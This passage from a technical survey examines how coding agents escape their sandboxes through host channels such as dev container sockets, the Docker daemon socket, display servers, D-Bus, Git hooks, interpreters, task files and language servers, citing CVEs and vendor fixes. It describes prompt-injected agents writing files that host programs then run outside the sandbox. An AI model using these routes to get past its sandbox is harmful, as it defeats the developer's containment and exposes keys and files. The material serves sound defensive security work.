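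INCIBE's *CVE-2021-31213* (2021) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 (high) and lists versions before 0.177.2 as affected. Microsoft's fix was to show a warning before the action starts. Hammond thought this was about the best Microsoft could do, because an attacker could vary both halves of the attack in many ways and legitimate projects need some of the same settings.

Hammond didn't think the flaw was serious, since programmers routinely download strangers' code and run it without a container. That comparison is reasonable for a developer who would otherwise have run the project directly, but less reassuring for someone who chose the container because they distrusted the project.

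The current version of the extension still relies on the developer's judgement. It prompts the developer to confirm that they trust a repository before cloning it into a container, and that they trust an existing container before attaching to it. Each prompt appears only once.

A coding agent can usually edit the project's files, including the container settings, so a developer who trusted the original settings may later rebuild the container from a version the agent has changed. The dev container template from Trail of Bits prevents this by making the settings folder read-only inside the container. This also means the agent can't add a tool to the settings, so the developer has to do it from the host.

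### Turning off forwarding

Demmel's *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers* gives the most detailed published method for hardening a dev container. It draws on The Red Guild's research into the editor's sockets. Demmel wants to limit the damage from malicious packages, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, and does not expect to eliminate the risk.

The first step is to keep the developer's credentials out of the container. Demmel doesn't copy SSH keys into it and blanks the variables that tell programs where to find the SSH and GPG agents. Two VS Code settings, `dev.containers.copyGitConfig` and `dev.containers.dockerCredentialHelper`, stop the editor from copying the host's Git settings or supplying Docker credentials.

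The agent can still read the project's history, create branches and commit changes, but it can't push, fetch from private repositories or sign commits with the developer's GPG key. The developer reviews the commits and pushes them from the host, which Demmel calls an "incredibly good compromise". This arrangement suits people who would review the work anyway, but not someone like Warski, whose agent is supposed to finish by opening a pull request. A token that works for only one repository would give the agent less access than forwarding all the developer's keys.

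### Removing inherited connections

VS Code points programs in the container to its sockets through environment variables, which are named values that each program passes to the programs it starts. Demmel removes these connections in three ways because no single method removes them all.

The container's settings can clear the variables, but VS Code restores several of them whenever it starts a new process. Demmel therefore also clears them in a script that runs at the start of each shell. Claude Code starts its shells in a non-interactive mode, and Debian's standard start-up file stops early in that mode. A script placed after that point would protect the developer's terminal but not the agent's.

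Clearing a variable hides a socket's address but leaves the socket open to any program that looks for it directly. So Demmel also deletes the socket files. VS Code creates some of them more than a minute after attaching, so a background job repeats the deletion every 30 seconds for about five minutes. VS Code doesn't recreate the command and Git sockets after that, and the editor keeps working without them.

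Without these connections, links in the container's terminal no longer open in the host's browser, and the developer can't open a file in the editor by typing a command there. Git can't use the host's HTTPS credentials, and the editor's Git panel may lose some features. Demmel treats display forwarding as a low risk, which is fair for Wayland. But X11 lets any connected program read the clipboard, so on an X11 desktop it's worth checking that the X11 connection is gone too.

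daaain, in *VS Code IPC Security Hardening*, a version of the guide written for coding agents to follow, acknowledges that a program could still find and use a socket during the first five minutes. Demmel considers this unlikely because the program would have to be ready and act quickly. However, Demmel's full configuration installs the project's packages before the clean-up begins, and malicious packages are one of the threats it is meant to contain. It is safer to wait for the clean-up to finish before running any of the project's code.

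Demmel also restricts the container itself. It has no sudo, the usual command for gaining administrator rights, and Docker runs the container's programs without special kernel privileges. If the agent needs another system tool, the developer has to add it to the container's build file and rebuild.

Demmel accepts some remaining risks. Internet access stays open, so data can leave the container, and the agent's own login token and any secrets in the project's environment file stay readable. Anthropic's sample dev container, which it offers for running Claude Code without permission prompts, adds firewall rules, but Anthropic still warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Claude Code's credentials.

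### Running the agent where no editor attaches

None of these steps removes the editor's main connection. The VS Code Server usually runs under the same account as the agent, so a malicious program in the container may be able to tamper with it. Calif suggests watching the server's folder for changes, but says this offers limited protection once an attacker fully controls the machine. Calif tested a connection over SSH, but dev containers use the same client-server design.

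A more thorough solution is to start the agent's container from an ordinary terminal and never attach an editor to it. The container then has no VS Code Server and inherits none of the connections in the table. The developer can open the same project folder in an editor on the host, or in a second container without an agent.

The first option loses much of the benefit of dev containers. Demmel uses them partly so that the editor's checks run in the same environment as the code, since developers otherwise see false errors when they forget to install a new dependency. An editor on the host also reads files the agent has written, and may run some of them. A second container lets the checks run in an environment close to the code's, but it takes more memory and work to maintain, and its editor server still reads the agent's files.

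Changes to VS Code in 2026 make it easier to leave an agent running with no window attached. GitHub (2026) announced a preview of agent sessions that run on remote machines and continue after the developer disconnects. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's account of the Agent Host, a separate process that keeps these sessions running. While the developer is disconnected, the remote machine has no window to send requests to and no forwarded SSH agent to use. Both can become available again when the developer reconnects to check the work.

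Since VS Code 1.145, released on 4 November 2026, developers can turn on a preview feature that loads pages from the remote machine in the editor's built-in browser, so they can try an application the agent is building. VS Code also offers a sandbox for the agent's terminal commands, and organisations can make its use compulsory. The sandbox can limit what a command does on the remote machine before the command reaches the editor's connections.

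### Testing the result

Demmel tests the finished container by trying actions that should fail, such as pushing to the repository, gaining administrator rights and starting another container. Demmel also checks for leftover variables and sockets, and confirms that ordinary work such as reading the Git history still succeeds. The accompanying guide on Tessl, a site that hosts instructions for coding agents, advises waiting and checking again if sockets are still present in the first five minutes. If they remain after that, the clean-up job isn't working.

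The agent's own shell is the right place to run these tests, because the developer's terminal may read different start-up files. A developer should also repeat them after updating the editor. In *SSH forwarding doesn’t work with dev containers*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user's forwarded socket appeared in the container and responded, but the keys didn't come through. Cursor said it was tracking the fault and had no date for a fix. Someone who tested only whether the keys worked would have concluded that forwarding was off, and a later update could then make the keys available to the agent.

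## Sockets of Docker and other local services

An SSH agent forwarded into a dev container signs requests on the host for programs in the container that can't read the keys. Other background services on a developer's computer also do work for any program that connects to them. Cohen and colleagues describe such a service as a second execution environment, because the sandbox limits the coding agent's own processes while the service runs with its own permissions. Their examples include build services, emulators and local databases. Docker is the most important case because many developers run it and its service can change almost anything on the computer.

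### What Docker's service can do

Docker runs programs in containers. The command that a developer types sends requests to a background service, the Docker daemon, which builds container images and starts and stops containers. On Linux, these requests normally go through a Unix socket. The daemon runs as root, the account with full control of the computer, unless someone has set it up in "rootless" mode.

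A request to start a container can name host folders to share with it. According to Docker's security documentation, a caller can share the host's entire file system this way, and the container can then change it without restriction. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. Members of the "docker" group normally have access to the socket, and Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon*, a check from an older security benchmark, treats membership as equivalent to full root access.

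The daemon doesn't check whether the caller could have done the same work itself, so it becomes a confused deputy if a sandboxed agent can connect.

Quarkslab's *Why is exposing the Docker socket a really bad idea* applies the claim about root access only to Linux. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a virtual machine, so root there is not root on the host. The virtual machine still shares folders with the host, which weakens this protection. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide to running coding agents securely, notes that Podman, a similar tool, gives its virtual machine on a Mac write access to the folder that holds every user's files, and that Docker Desktop is no more restrictive. A process that can use the socket may be unable to change macOS itself but can still reach the developer's keys and source code.

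### Why agents are given the socket

Containers make it easy for an agent to start a database for testing and delete it afterwards. Docker's *Advanced configurations* also lists building images and using Docker Compose, which starts several containers from one settings file. In January 2026, Docker's sandbox for agents had an option to pass in the host's socket. Docker warned that this gave the agent root-level access and a possible way out of the sandbox, and advised using the option only with fully trusted code.

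Some sandboxes passed the socket in automatically. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes one that did so through version 1.15. A user reported this as a sandbox escape on 25 July 2026, and version 1.16.0, released the same day, made passing the socket in optional.

According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, a developer who runs Gemini CLI in a container must share the host's Docker socket with it if they want it to isolate commands in other containers. The commands then run separately, but Gemini CLI's own container can control Docker on the host.

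In Claude Code, a developer can instead exclude Docker commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that Claude could then, for example, write a Docker Compose settings file and run it with the developer's full access. Excluded commands still go through Claude Code's normal approval rules, so the developer may be able to refuse them. Apache Magpie rejects both this approach and direct access to the socket because each gives the agent unrestricted access to the host through the daemon.

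### File permissions and network rules

The operating system determines whether a sandbox's file rules or network rules apply to a Unix socket. The table shows which controls can block access to a service. Abstract sockets are Unix sockets on Linux that have a name but no file.

| Control | Socket shown as a file | Abstract socket | Local network port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account permissions on the file | Yes | No | No |
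| Hiding the file from the sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Separate network on Linux | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seccomp filter for Unix sockets on Linux | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seatbelt network rules on macOS | Yes | Not used on macOS | Yes |

Docker's daemon originally listened on a local port. Docker switched to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2 because web pages could make a visitor's browser send requests to the port, the same weakness that later affected editor bridges. The socket let administrators use file permissions to control who could connect, but in Docker 1.0.0 every user of the computer could read and write it, according to OSV's *GHSA-wxj3-qwv4-cvfm* (2022).

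On Linux, a process needs write permission on a socket's file to connect. Mounting the file read-only in a container does not prevent the connection, because a read-only mount blocks changes to the file, not messages sent through the socket. Giving the container a separate network does not block the socket either, so the sandbox has to hide the file or forbid Unix sockets.

Abstract sockets belong to a network, so a program that shares the host's network can reach the host's abstract sockets. NCC Group noticed that a container sharing the host's network could see the sockets of host services. This led to CVE-2020-15257, a flaw in containerd, the software that Docker uses to run containers. The fix replaced the abstract socket with one protected by file permissions.

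Claude Code's seccomp filter on Linux blocks either all Unix sockets or none, because seccomp cannot read the file name in a request. Apache Magpie found that with the filter active, commands could not use a signing agent even when they had access to its folder. Turning the filter off restores the connection but also opens every other socket visible in the sandbox, so the developer must hide those.

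Anthropic lists the filter as optional, so it is worth checking whether it is installed. The check matters most on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, where Linux programs start Windows programs by sending a request to the host through a Unix socket. Without the filter, sandboxed commands can send that request too.

Seatbelt on macOS is more selective. It has separate permissions for seeing a socket's file and connecting to the socket, and it can allow a single socket by its path. A developer can therefore give an agent access to a test database's socket without also giving it access to Docker's.

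Mac programs also use Mach services, background services that they look up by name through launchd, the system's service manager. Claude Code's Seatbelt profile blocks access to the services that check website certificates and read the keychain, so GitHub's command-line program fails inside the sandbox. Because Claude Code has no setting to allow individual Mach services, Apache Magpie runs GitHub's program outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access.

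Network ports can expose a service even when the sandbox has no access to its socket. CVE-2025-9074 let programs in containers send privileged requests to Docker Desktop's service over its internal network. GCVE's *GHSA-4xcq-3fjf-xfqw* (2025) states that this worked even with Docker Desktop's extra protection, Enhanced Container Isolation, turned on. In some Windows setups, these programs could also access the host's drive with the developer's permissions. Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.44.3.

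Developers sometimes give a coding agent access to every local port without meaning to. Apache Magpie suggests adding "localhost" to Claude Code's allowed destinations so that tests can reach the servers they start, and correctly notes that no traffic leaves the computer. But Claude Code treats an entry without a port number as permission for every port, including those of databases and build services. Adding the test server's port number to the entry avoids this.

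### How the vendors answered Pillar's report

In July 2026, Pillar reported that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could use Docker's service on a Mac to act outside their sandboxes. The advisory for this finding, GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc, covers only Cursor. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) describes the same flaw and lists a severity score of 7.7 (high). On Macs with Docker Desktop and a tool for dev containers installed, an agent could change files in the developer's home folder and run commands on the host without another permission prompt. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

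Published accounts differ on the other two products. Cohen and colleagues' overview has a single entry for all three products and marks it as fixed, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also reports the issue as resolved. *One Docker socket to rule them all*, by Lisichkin (2026), who found the issue, is better evidence because it reports each vendor's answer separately.

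| Product | Accepted as a flaw? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Yes | Fix and public advisory |
| Codex | In part. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended | Reward paid, but classed as informational and given no CVE |
| Gemini CLI | No. The team considered the risk documented | No fix reported |

OpenAI reasoned that the escape did not work by default because Codex's current permission system blocks Unix sockets unless the user allows them. OpenAI's *Permissions* calls socket access a "local escape hatch" for tools such as Docker and advises using it sparingly. But the permission system's block on sockets depends on a network proxy that is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Network access is also off by default, which blocks the socket on a Mac. A developer who turns on network access should also turn on the proxy, because otherwise outbound access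 is unrestricted.

Google's answer is less convincing. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* states that the default macOS profile restricts writing but allows network access and broad reading. It doesn't explain that the Docker service can undo the restriction on writing. Gemini CLI also has stricter profiles that limit reading and send network traffic through a proxy.

### Displays and message buses

A Linux desktop has other services that act for any program connected to them, such as the display server. An agent needs a display to test a graphical application, and developers sometimes give it access to their own. IBM warns users of its coding agent, Bob, that graphical programs typically won't work in Bob's sandbox because the sandbox isolates the display.

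X11 was designed for programs that trust each other. By default, a program connected to the display can capture the contents of other windows, record what the developer types in them, and send them keystrokes. A sandboxed program with access to the X11 socket could therefore type into a terminal outside the sandbox, even if the program has its own pseudoterminal.

X11 has an extension that marks programs as untrusted and restricts them, but many applications work badly under it. For testing, a second X11 server inside the sandbox is usually better. It can draw to memory instead of a screen, so the agent can take screenshots of the application without connecting to the developer's desktop.

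Wayland isolates programs from each other by design. The compositor, which draws the desktop and handles input, sends keystrokes only to the window that has focus and doesn't let programs read each other's windows. To record the screen, a program normally has to request access through a separate service, and the user decides whether to grant it.

This protection depends on the compositor, and some compositors let any program that connects capture the screen or simulate typing. Most Wayland desktops also run an X11 server for older applications, and programs connected to it can still observe each other. A sandbox that exposes only the Wayland socket gives the agent much less access than one that exposes both.

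Linux desktop programs also exchange requests through D-Bus, a message bus. The system bus connects services for the whole computer, and each login session has its own bus for the user's programs. Services on the session bus can include the password store and the manager that starts background programs. Full access to the session bus can therefore let a sandboxed program do much of what the developer can do.

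Flatpak handles this by connecting the application to a proxy, which holds the real connection and forwards only messages to services that the application may use. By default, an application can register its own name and contact services called portals, which are designed for untrusted callers. For example, when an application asks a portal for a file, a file chooser opens outside the sandbox and the application receives only what the user selects.

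An application's maker can request access to more services, and each may allow a great deal. Flatpak has a service for development tools that runs commands on the host, and some code editors distributed through Flatpak have permission to use it. An agent inside such an editor is barely confined. Bubblewrap alone doesn't filter the bus, so the agent's maker has to hide the bus's socket or add a filtering proxy. Hiding the socket is simpler, since most compilers and tests don't need the bus.

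### Limiting access to Docker

Blocking the socket completely is the safest option for an agent that only edits code and runs ordinary tests. Anything that needs a container then has to wait for the developer, who may run a container file the agent wrote.

A filtering proxy gives the agent limited access to Docker. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, holds the connection to the daemon and refuses some requests. It has to check the details of each request, because the same type of request can start a harmless container or one that shares the host's whole disk.

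VulnCheck's *docker-socket-proxy through 0.5.0 Insufficient Access Control Granularity Exposes Container Filesystems* describes a widely used proxy that let callers with permission to read information about containers also download all the files inside them. Docker can itself restrict the requests a container may send, but exploitDog's *GHSA-g3fh-rgmp-4frg* (2025) describes a bug that made Docker ignore those restrictions. Either control could allow far more than intended even when its settings looked correct.

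Apache Magpie's gateway is a stricter proxy built for coding agents. It blocks requests to share host folders outside an approved list and limits the agent to containers that carry the project's label. It also blocks BuildKit, Docker's newer build system, because it cannot inspect BuildKit's messages. Partly for this reason, the development environment of Apache Airflow, a large open-source project, does not work through the gateway. When the gateway blocks a request, the agent is supposed to stop and show the developer the log instead of looking for a workaround.

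A proxy still lets the agent run code in containers. Those containers run outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent's network limits do not apply to them. The proxy or Docker has to restrict their network access separately.

In rootless mode, the daemon runs under a user account instead of as root, so a caller can no longer take over the whole computer through it. If that account is the developer's, the agent can still use the daemon to reach the keys and files that the sandbox was meant to protect. Running the daemon under a separate account with access only to the project prevents this, though it causes some trouble with file ownership.

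A service can also have its own sandbox, as Docker Desktop's server for running language models locally does on macOS. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the sandbox's rules allowed too much, so code running inside the server's process could escape and act as the user. Docker has released a fix.

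An agent that needs all of Docker's features is best given a separate daemon in a virtual machine that doesn't share the developer's home folder. Docker's newer agent sandboxes work this way. The agent can build images and start privileged containers, and its requests go to the daemon inside the virtual machine instead of the developer's own.

The virtual machine still needs some connections. According to the software blog Arrange Act Assert, Docker keeps the token for the agent's own service on the host but copies credentials for image registries into a file that the agent can read. The blog advises limiting each credential to the sandbox that needs it. The virtual machine can also pass signing requests to an SSH agent on the host.

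OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that Docker's list of allowed network destinations for these sandboxes did not apply to DNS lookups, which can carry data out of the sandbox.

Copying the agent's work out of the virtual machine creates another connection to the host. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes CVE-2026-17106, a flaw in Docker's command for copying files out of a container. A malicious container could make the command overwrite files outside the folder the developer had chosen. Docker confirmed that the copy command for its agent sandboxes had the same flaw. The virtual machine's isolation did not prevent this because the command ran on the host with the developer's rights.

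## Project files and language servers that run code on the host

Docker's copying flaw depended on a faulty command on the host. When an agent works in the developer's project folder, nobody has to copy anything, because the editor, Git and other host programs already read the same files. Some of those files name programs to run, and some are programs themselves. Most of Pillar's escapes used such files.

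### Why project files are partly code

A project has to include instructions for its tools because editors don't come configured to build or test every project. Many of these instructions are in files that look like lists of preferences. For example, a project's editor settings can specify the path to a formatter or compiler, and the editor runs whatever program is at that path.

Tasks and hooks are more obviously commands. A task is a named job, such as building the project, and some editors can start one when the developer opens the folder. A hook runs automatically when a particular event occurs, such as a Git commit or the end of a coding agent's turn.

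Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's packages and its own interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects* that editors run the interpreter of every virtual environment they discover. Git's metadata, which holds a repository's history and settings, can also name helper programs that Git starts during routine commands. The makers of the editor Zed warn that a shell prompt may run Git commands every time it appears, without the developer typing any.

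These conventions are older than coding agents. Cohen and colleagues argue that the conventions rested on the assumption that people write such files and review them in the usual way. An agent may change a settings file among dozens of other edits, and the change stays in the folder after the session ends.

### IDEsaster

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a broad survey of the problem based on six months of testing IDEs (integrated development environments, editors with built-in tools for building and debugging) that include AI agents. The Hacker News reported more than 30 flaws, 24 with CVE identifiers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' agent Junie.

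Marzouk's attacks combined a prompt injection, agent tools that needed no approval, and an ordinary feature of the editor. Earlier attacks had mostly used a vulnerable tool or changed the agent's own configuration. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of these products "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", because its features had been there for years and seemed safe.

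In one group of attacks, the agent read a sensitive file and then wrote a project file that referred to an outside server. The editor automatically contacted that server, and its request included the sensitive data. Cursor, Roo Code and Junie each received a CVE for this. Copilot and Amazon's editor Kiro did not receive one, and Anthropic addressed the problem by adding a security warning to Claude Code.

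Other attacks changed the editor's settings so that the editor started a program the attacker chose. These attacks worked only if the agent could write files without approval, which the products allowed by default inside the workspace. The developer didn't have to click anything or reopen the project.

Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that 100% of the tested products were vulnerable. This figure is good evidence of a shared cause. Several of the ten products the article names are built on VS Code or run inside it, so a single VS Code feature can expose many of them. The figure is weaker evidence of how dangerous each product was, because "vulnerable" covers both a leak of one file and full control of the developer's account, and some attacks depended on settings that a developer could change.

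Marzouk advises people to use these products only with projects and files they trust, and their makers to give the model's tools as few privileges as possible and run commands in a sandbox. The cases that followed in 2026 involved products that already had a sandbox.

### Hooks and a settings file that did not exist

Claude Code lets a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically, in a settings file. Cursor read that file too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) reports that before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run these hooks when an agent's turn ended, without asking the developer specifically about them. A malicious repository could include the settings file, or the sandboxed agent could create it. In both cases, the commands ran in the developer's own account and could run again after later turns. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 (high).

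Pillar found this flaw, which complicates listing the files to protect. A list based on Cursor's own documentation might well have omitted a settings file that belongs to another company's agent. Zed likewise reads task files written for VS Code.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code protected its own settings before version 2.1.2. On Linux, Claude Code used bubblewrap to make sensitive files read-only inside the sandbox. It protected the developer's local settings file, but not the project's main settings file if that file was missing at start-up. Because the folder was writable, malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and put hooks in it, which Claude Code would run with the host's privileges the next time it started.

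Many projects have no such file, so many were probably unprotected. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the advisory to 6 February 2026 and scores its severity at 7.7 (high). MITRE's record listed no known exploitation on that day.

### A Python interpreter

In Cursor on macOS, the agent could replace the Python interpreter in a project's virtual environment. Microsoft's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, would then run the replacement while looking for interpreters to offer the developer. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) states that the replacement could change files outside the workspace and launch applications. It rates the flaw 7.7 (high) and lists version 3.1.2 as the fix.

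Pillar had published this finding in July as advisory GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c, and the CVE identifier followed on 11 August. The fix came one version later than Cursor's other fixes from the same research, so a developer who stopped updating at 3.0.0 remained exposed.

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-73217* recommends updating and checking existing virtual environments for altered interpreters. The check is sensible because the update closes the route but doesn't undo changes an agent has already made to an interpreter. For people who can't update, it suggests keeping virtual environments outside the folder that the agent can write to.

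### Git's metadata and commands

Cursor needed at least two rounds of Git-related fixes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how a prompt-injected agent could change Git's settings and hooks inside the project because the sandbox did not protect them properly. Git would run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox the next time something triggered them, without any action by the user. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5, in February 2026.

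Pillar's *Git directories do not have to be called .git* describes a way past rules that protect specific paths. Git recognises a repository by what a folder contains, whatever the folder is called, so these rules missed Git metadata kept elsewhere. Cursor's Git extension ran a helper program named in that metadata. Cursor changed this in version 3.0.0.

Codex let some Git commands run without approval because their names suggested that they only read the repository. But Git's options can change what a command does, and Commey explains that one of these commands could overwrite Git's settings. A later routine command ran a program named in the new settings. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

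Cohen and colleagues conclude that a rule has to account for the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in and the settings it will load. This is hard to do with a list, since Git alone has hundreds of options. Commey argues that only a sandbox can make interpreters such as Python safe, because they accept any program as input and checking their arguments is not enough.

### Tasks in Antigravity

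Antigravity has a Secure Mode that is supposed to restrict the agent. Pillar's researchers had the agent write a task file in VS Code's format, and the editor later ran the task automatically on the host. Google left the flaw unpatched.

The table sets these cases side by side. The scores come from two versions of CVSS, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the host trusted | Product | Identifier | Severity | First fixed version |
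|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks in the project's Claude settings | Cursor | CVE-2026-48124 | 8.5 | 3.0.0 |
| A settings file missing at start-up | Claude Code | CVE-2026-25725 | 7.7 | 2.1.2 |
| The project's Python interpreter | Cursor on macOS | CVE-2026-73217 | 7.7 | 3.1.2 |
| Git settings and hooks | Cursor | CVE-2026-26268 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Git metadata under another name | Cursor | None in July 2026 | No score | 3.0.0 |
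| A Git command with a harmless name | Codex | None in July 2026 | High, by OpenAI's reward | 0.95.0 |
| A VS Code task file | Antigravity | None in July 2026 | Downgraded by Google | No fix reported |

### What a language server does when a project opens

In all of these cases, a host program ran something that the program's developers had not meant an agent to control. Language servers are harder to judge because some run a project's code by design.

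A language server is a background program that analyses a project and provides the editor with code completion, error reports and navigation. The editor starts a server for each language it finds and communicates with it through the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a shared protocol that lets one server work with many editors. The server identifies which files belong to the project, which packages they depend on, and what each name in the code refers to.

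A language server can analyze some languages just by reading the files, but Rust is harder. A Rust package can include a build script, a program that runs before compilation, for instance to find a library on the computer. It can also contain procedural macros, which are programs the compiler runs to generate code. A function generated by a macro doesn't appear in any source file, so a server that never ran the macro would mark every call to that function as an error.

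The usual language server for Rust, rust-analyzer, "assumes that all code is trusted", according to its security page. The page lists some of the ways a project can make the server run arbitrary code. Build scripts and procedural macros run by default. Project files can also replace the Rust compiler with a different program, and the project's VS Code settings can do the same for the formatter or for rust-analyzer itself.

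According to another page of rust-analyzer's documentation, the server makes no network connections of its own, but it calls Cargo, Rust's package manager, which downloads the project's dependencies. The build scripts and macros in those dependencies "can do anything". JetBrains' *Project security* lists much the same actions for RustRover, its own Rust editor, so switching to it doesn't avoid the problem. RustRover does ask users whether they trust a project when they first open it.

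In Ruby, even the list of a project's dependencies, the Gemfile, is a program. Ruby LSP's security page says that the server installs the dependencies when it starts, which runs the Gemfile and may run code from the packages. The server also loads add-ons, which can come from those packages or from files anywhere in the workspace. The page compares trusting a project to running Ruby's normal installation command in its folder.

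The comparison fits a developer deciding whether to open a newly downloaded repository, but it fits a coding agent less well. Ruby LSP repeats the installation when it detects a change to the Gemfile, so an agent that adds a package during ordinary work causes the server to install that package on the host, outside the agent's sandbox. The server does not run in a folder that the developer has declined to trust, but developers normally trust the folder where an agent works.

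### Flaws in language-server settings

A language server that runs project code by design can still have security flaws. In several recent cases, the settings alone determined which program the editor started, so an attacker didn't need to change the project's code.

Zed loaded language-server settings from a file in the project, and those settings could contain shell commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68432* (2025), the commands ran with the user's privileges when the user opened a file in the matching language. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025) describes the same weakness in Zed's settings for MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools. In that case, opening the project was enough to run the commands.

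The security company Mindgard found the language-server flaw on 14 November 2025 and told Zed two days later (Mindgard, *Zed IDE LSP Configuration Code Execution*, 2025). Zed released a fix for both flaws on 17 December, in preview version 0.218.2. *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* (Zed, 2025) presented the change as the company's first step towards safe defaults. New projects now open in a restricted mode until the user trusts them. According to Zed's documentation, this mode ignores the project's settings and tasks, and does not install or start its language servers or MCP servers.

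The fix protects well against a malicious download, but less well against an agent that changes the settings of a project the user already trusts. Zed warns about this gap and recommends, among other things, turning off language servers that run code from the project.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34060* (2026) reports that Ruby LSP's VS Code extension copied a project setting, unchecked, into a Gemfile it generated, so text in the setting could run as Ruby code. Versions 0.10.2 of the extension and 0.26.9 of the language server fixed this in March. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48122* (2026) reported several more settings that could point the extension to a different Ruby program or Gemfile. Version 0.10.4 of the extension fixed this, and other editors were not affected.

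This is arguably a flaw even though Ruby LSP already runs the code of any project the developer trusts, because someone who reads a project's Ruby files before trusting it may not think to read its editor settings. The August flaw's medium rating reflects some doubt about this. Assessors have trouble agreeing on such cases. The March flaw, for example, scores 9.8 (critical) under version 3 of CVSS and 7.1 under version 4.

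### Language Servers for AWS

The most serious of these cases involved cloud credentials. Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, has plugins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio that all include a component called Language Servers for AWS (Amazon Web Services). This component read a file of MCP settings from the open project and started the servers listed there. Those servers inherited the developer's environment, which often includes cloud keys, access tokens and the connection to an SSH agent (The Hacker News, 2026).

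Researchers at the security company Wiz showed that a project file in a repository could run code and obtain the developer's active AWS session. An attacker could then do whatever the developer's cloud permissions allowed, which for some developers includes accessing production systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, has a severity score of 8.5 (high).

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) emphasises that the user first had to trust the workspace, while Wiz emphasised that nobody asked the user about the MCP servers. Both statements are accurate. With the fix, the plugin flags any MCP server it doesn't recognise and lets the developer reject the command before it runs, which suggests that Amazon saw some merit in Wiz's point.

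The companion flaw, CVE-2026-12958, involves symbolic links, which are files that point to another file or folder, possibly elsewhere on the disk. Language Servers for AWS did not check where a link in the project led, so the software could write to files outside the workspace.

Wiz reported the MCP flaw on 20 April 2026 and observed a fix on 12 May. AWS published its bulletin on 23 June. The Hacker News reported no known exploitation. Version 1.65.0 of the component fixed the MCP flaw, but only version 1.69.0 fixed both flaws.

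| Editor | First Amazon Q plugin version with both fixes |
|---|---|
| Eclipse | 2.7.4 |
| JetBrains editors | 4.3 |
| Visual Studio | 1.94.0.0 |
| VS Code | 2.20 |

The component normally updates itself when the developer reloads the editor, but a restricted company network can block the update. AWS offers no workaround.

MCP settings in a project had caused similar problems in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536), Cursor (CVE-2025-54136) and Codex (CVE-2025-61260). In Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615), text from an attacker could cause a malicious server to be added to the settings. The Hacker News reasonably concludes that a product should treat settings from a repository as untrusted and ask before launching any program they specify.

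### The Rust developers' argument about sandboxing

Asking developers for permission to run a project's code doesn't help much when they need that code to run. A Rust developer who wants accurate errors, for example, has to let the project's macros run. Participants in *Build Security* (2026), an April thread on the Rust developers' forum, discussed whether Rust should confine macros instead.

The thread began with a proposal to list the packages that may use build scripts and to bar most macros from the parts of Rust's standard library that access files and the network. Others soon pointed out that a macro is compiled code, so it can bypass the standard library and call the operating system directly. Several people concluded that only a sandbox outside the language would work, such as one based on WebAssembly, a format for programs that can do only what their runtime permits.

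The strongest argument for the sandbox came from people who wanted to read code safely. One participant pointed out that users know that running unfamiliar code is dangerous, but don't expect danger from viewing it in an editor. Someone who opens a suspicious package to look for malware may run the malware by doing so. Another participant wanted the sandbox so that builds would write only to their output folder and have no network access, because a build that downloads something stops working when the download disappears.

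Others doubted that the work was worth it, because a malicious package blocked during the build can act seconds later, when the developer tests the program. One participant, who asked to be convinced, called a build sandbox a huge effort that would protect only half of the process, and preferred tools that examine both building and running. A reply in *Build Security* noted that Cackle, the tool offered as an example, also sandboxes build scripts, and that its users are instructed to install bubblewrap for this purpose.

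The person who had described the danger of viewing code also raised the fear of false security, that an incomplete sandbox might persuade people to open things they would otherwise avoid. This participant thought that sandboxing build scripts was hopeless, because many of them have to search the computer for libraries, but that they are usually short enough to review. Macros are harder to review, and a cleverly written one can behave well whenever it detects that someone is inspecting it, but they are easier to sandbox because most need no access to the computer. Reviewing the scripts and sandboxing the macros would make it safe to browse code, though not to run it.

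This seems to be the best answer in the thread for human readers, but it helps less with a coding agent. The agent can write a new build script at any time, and the language server may run it before the developer has reviewed anything.

Rust's developers had already accepted a proposal to add sandboxing, and Cargo has an experimental setting that lets people try their own sandbox for build scripts. According to one participant, the main obstacle is that nobody has done the work. *Cargo security wishlist*, a blog post from July 2026, calls for macros and build scripts to be off by default and for a WebAssembly sandbox around the rest.

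### Where the server should run

If the build runs in a sandbox, the language server could run there too, with no more access than the code it analyses. But it would still have to exchange messages with the editor, which is outside the sandbox.

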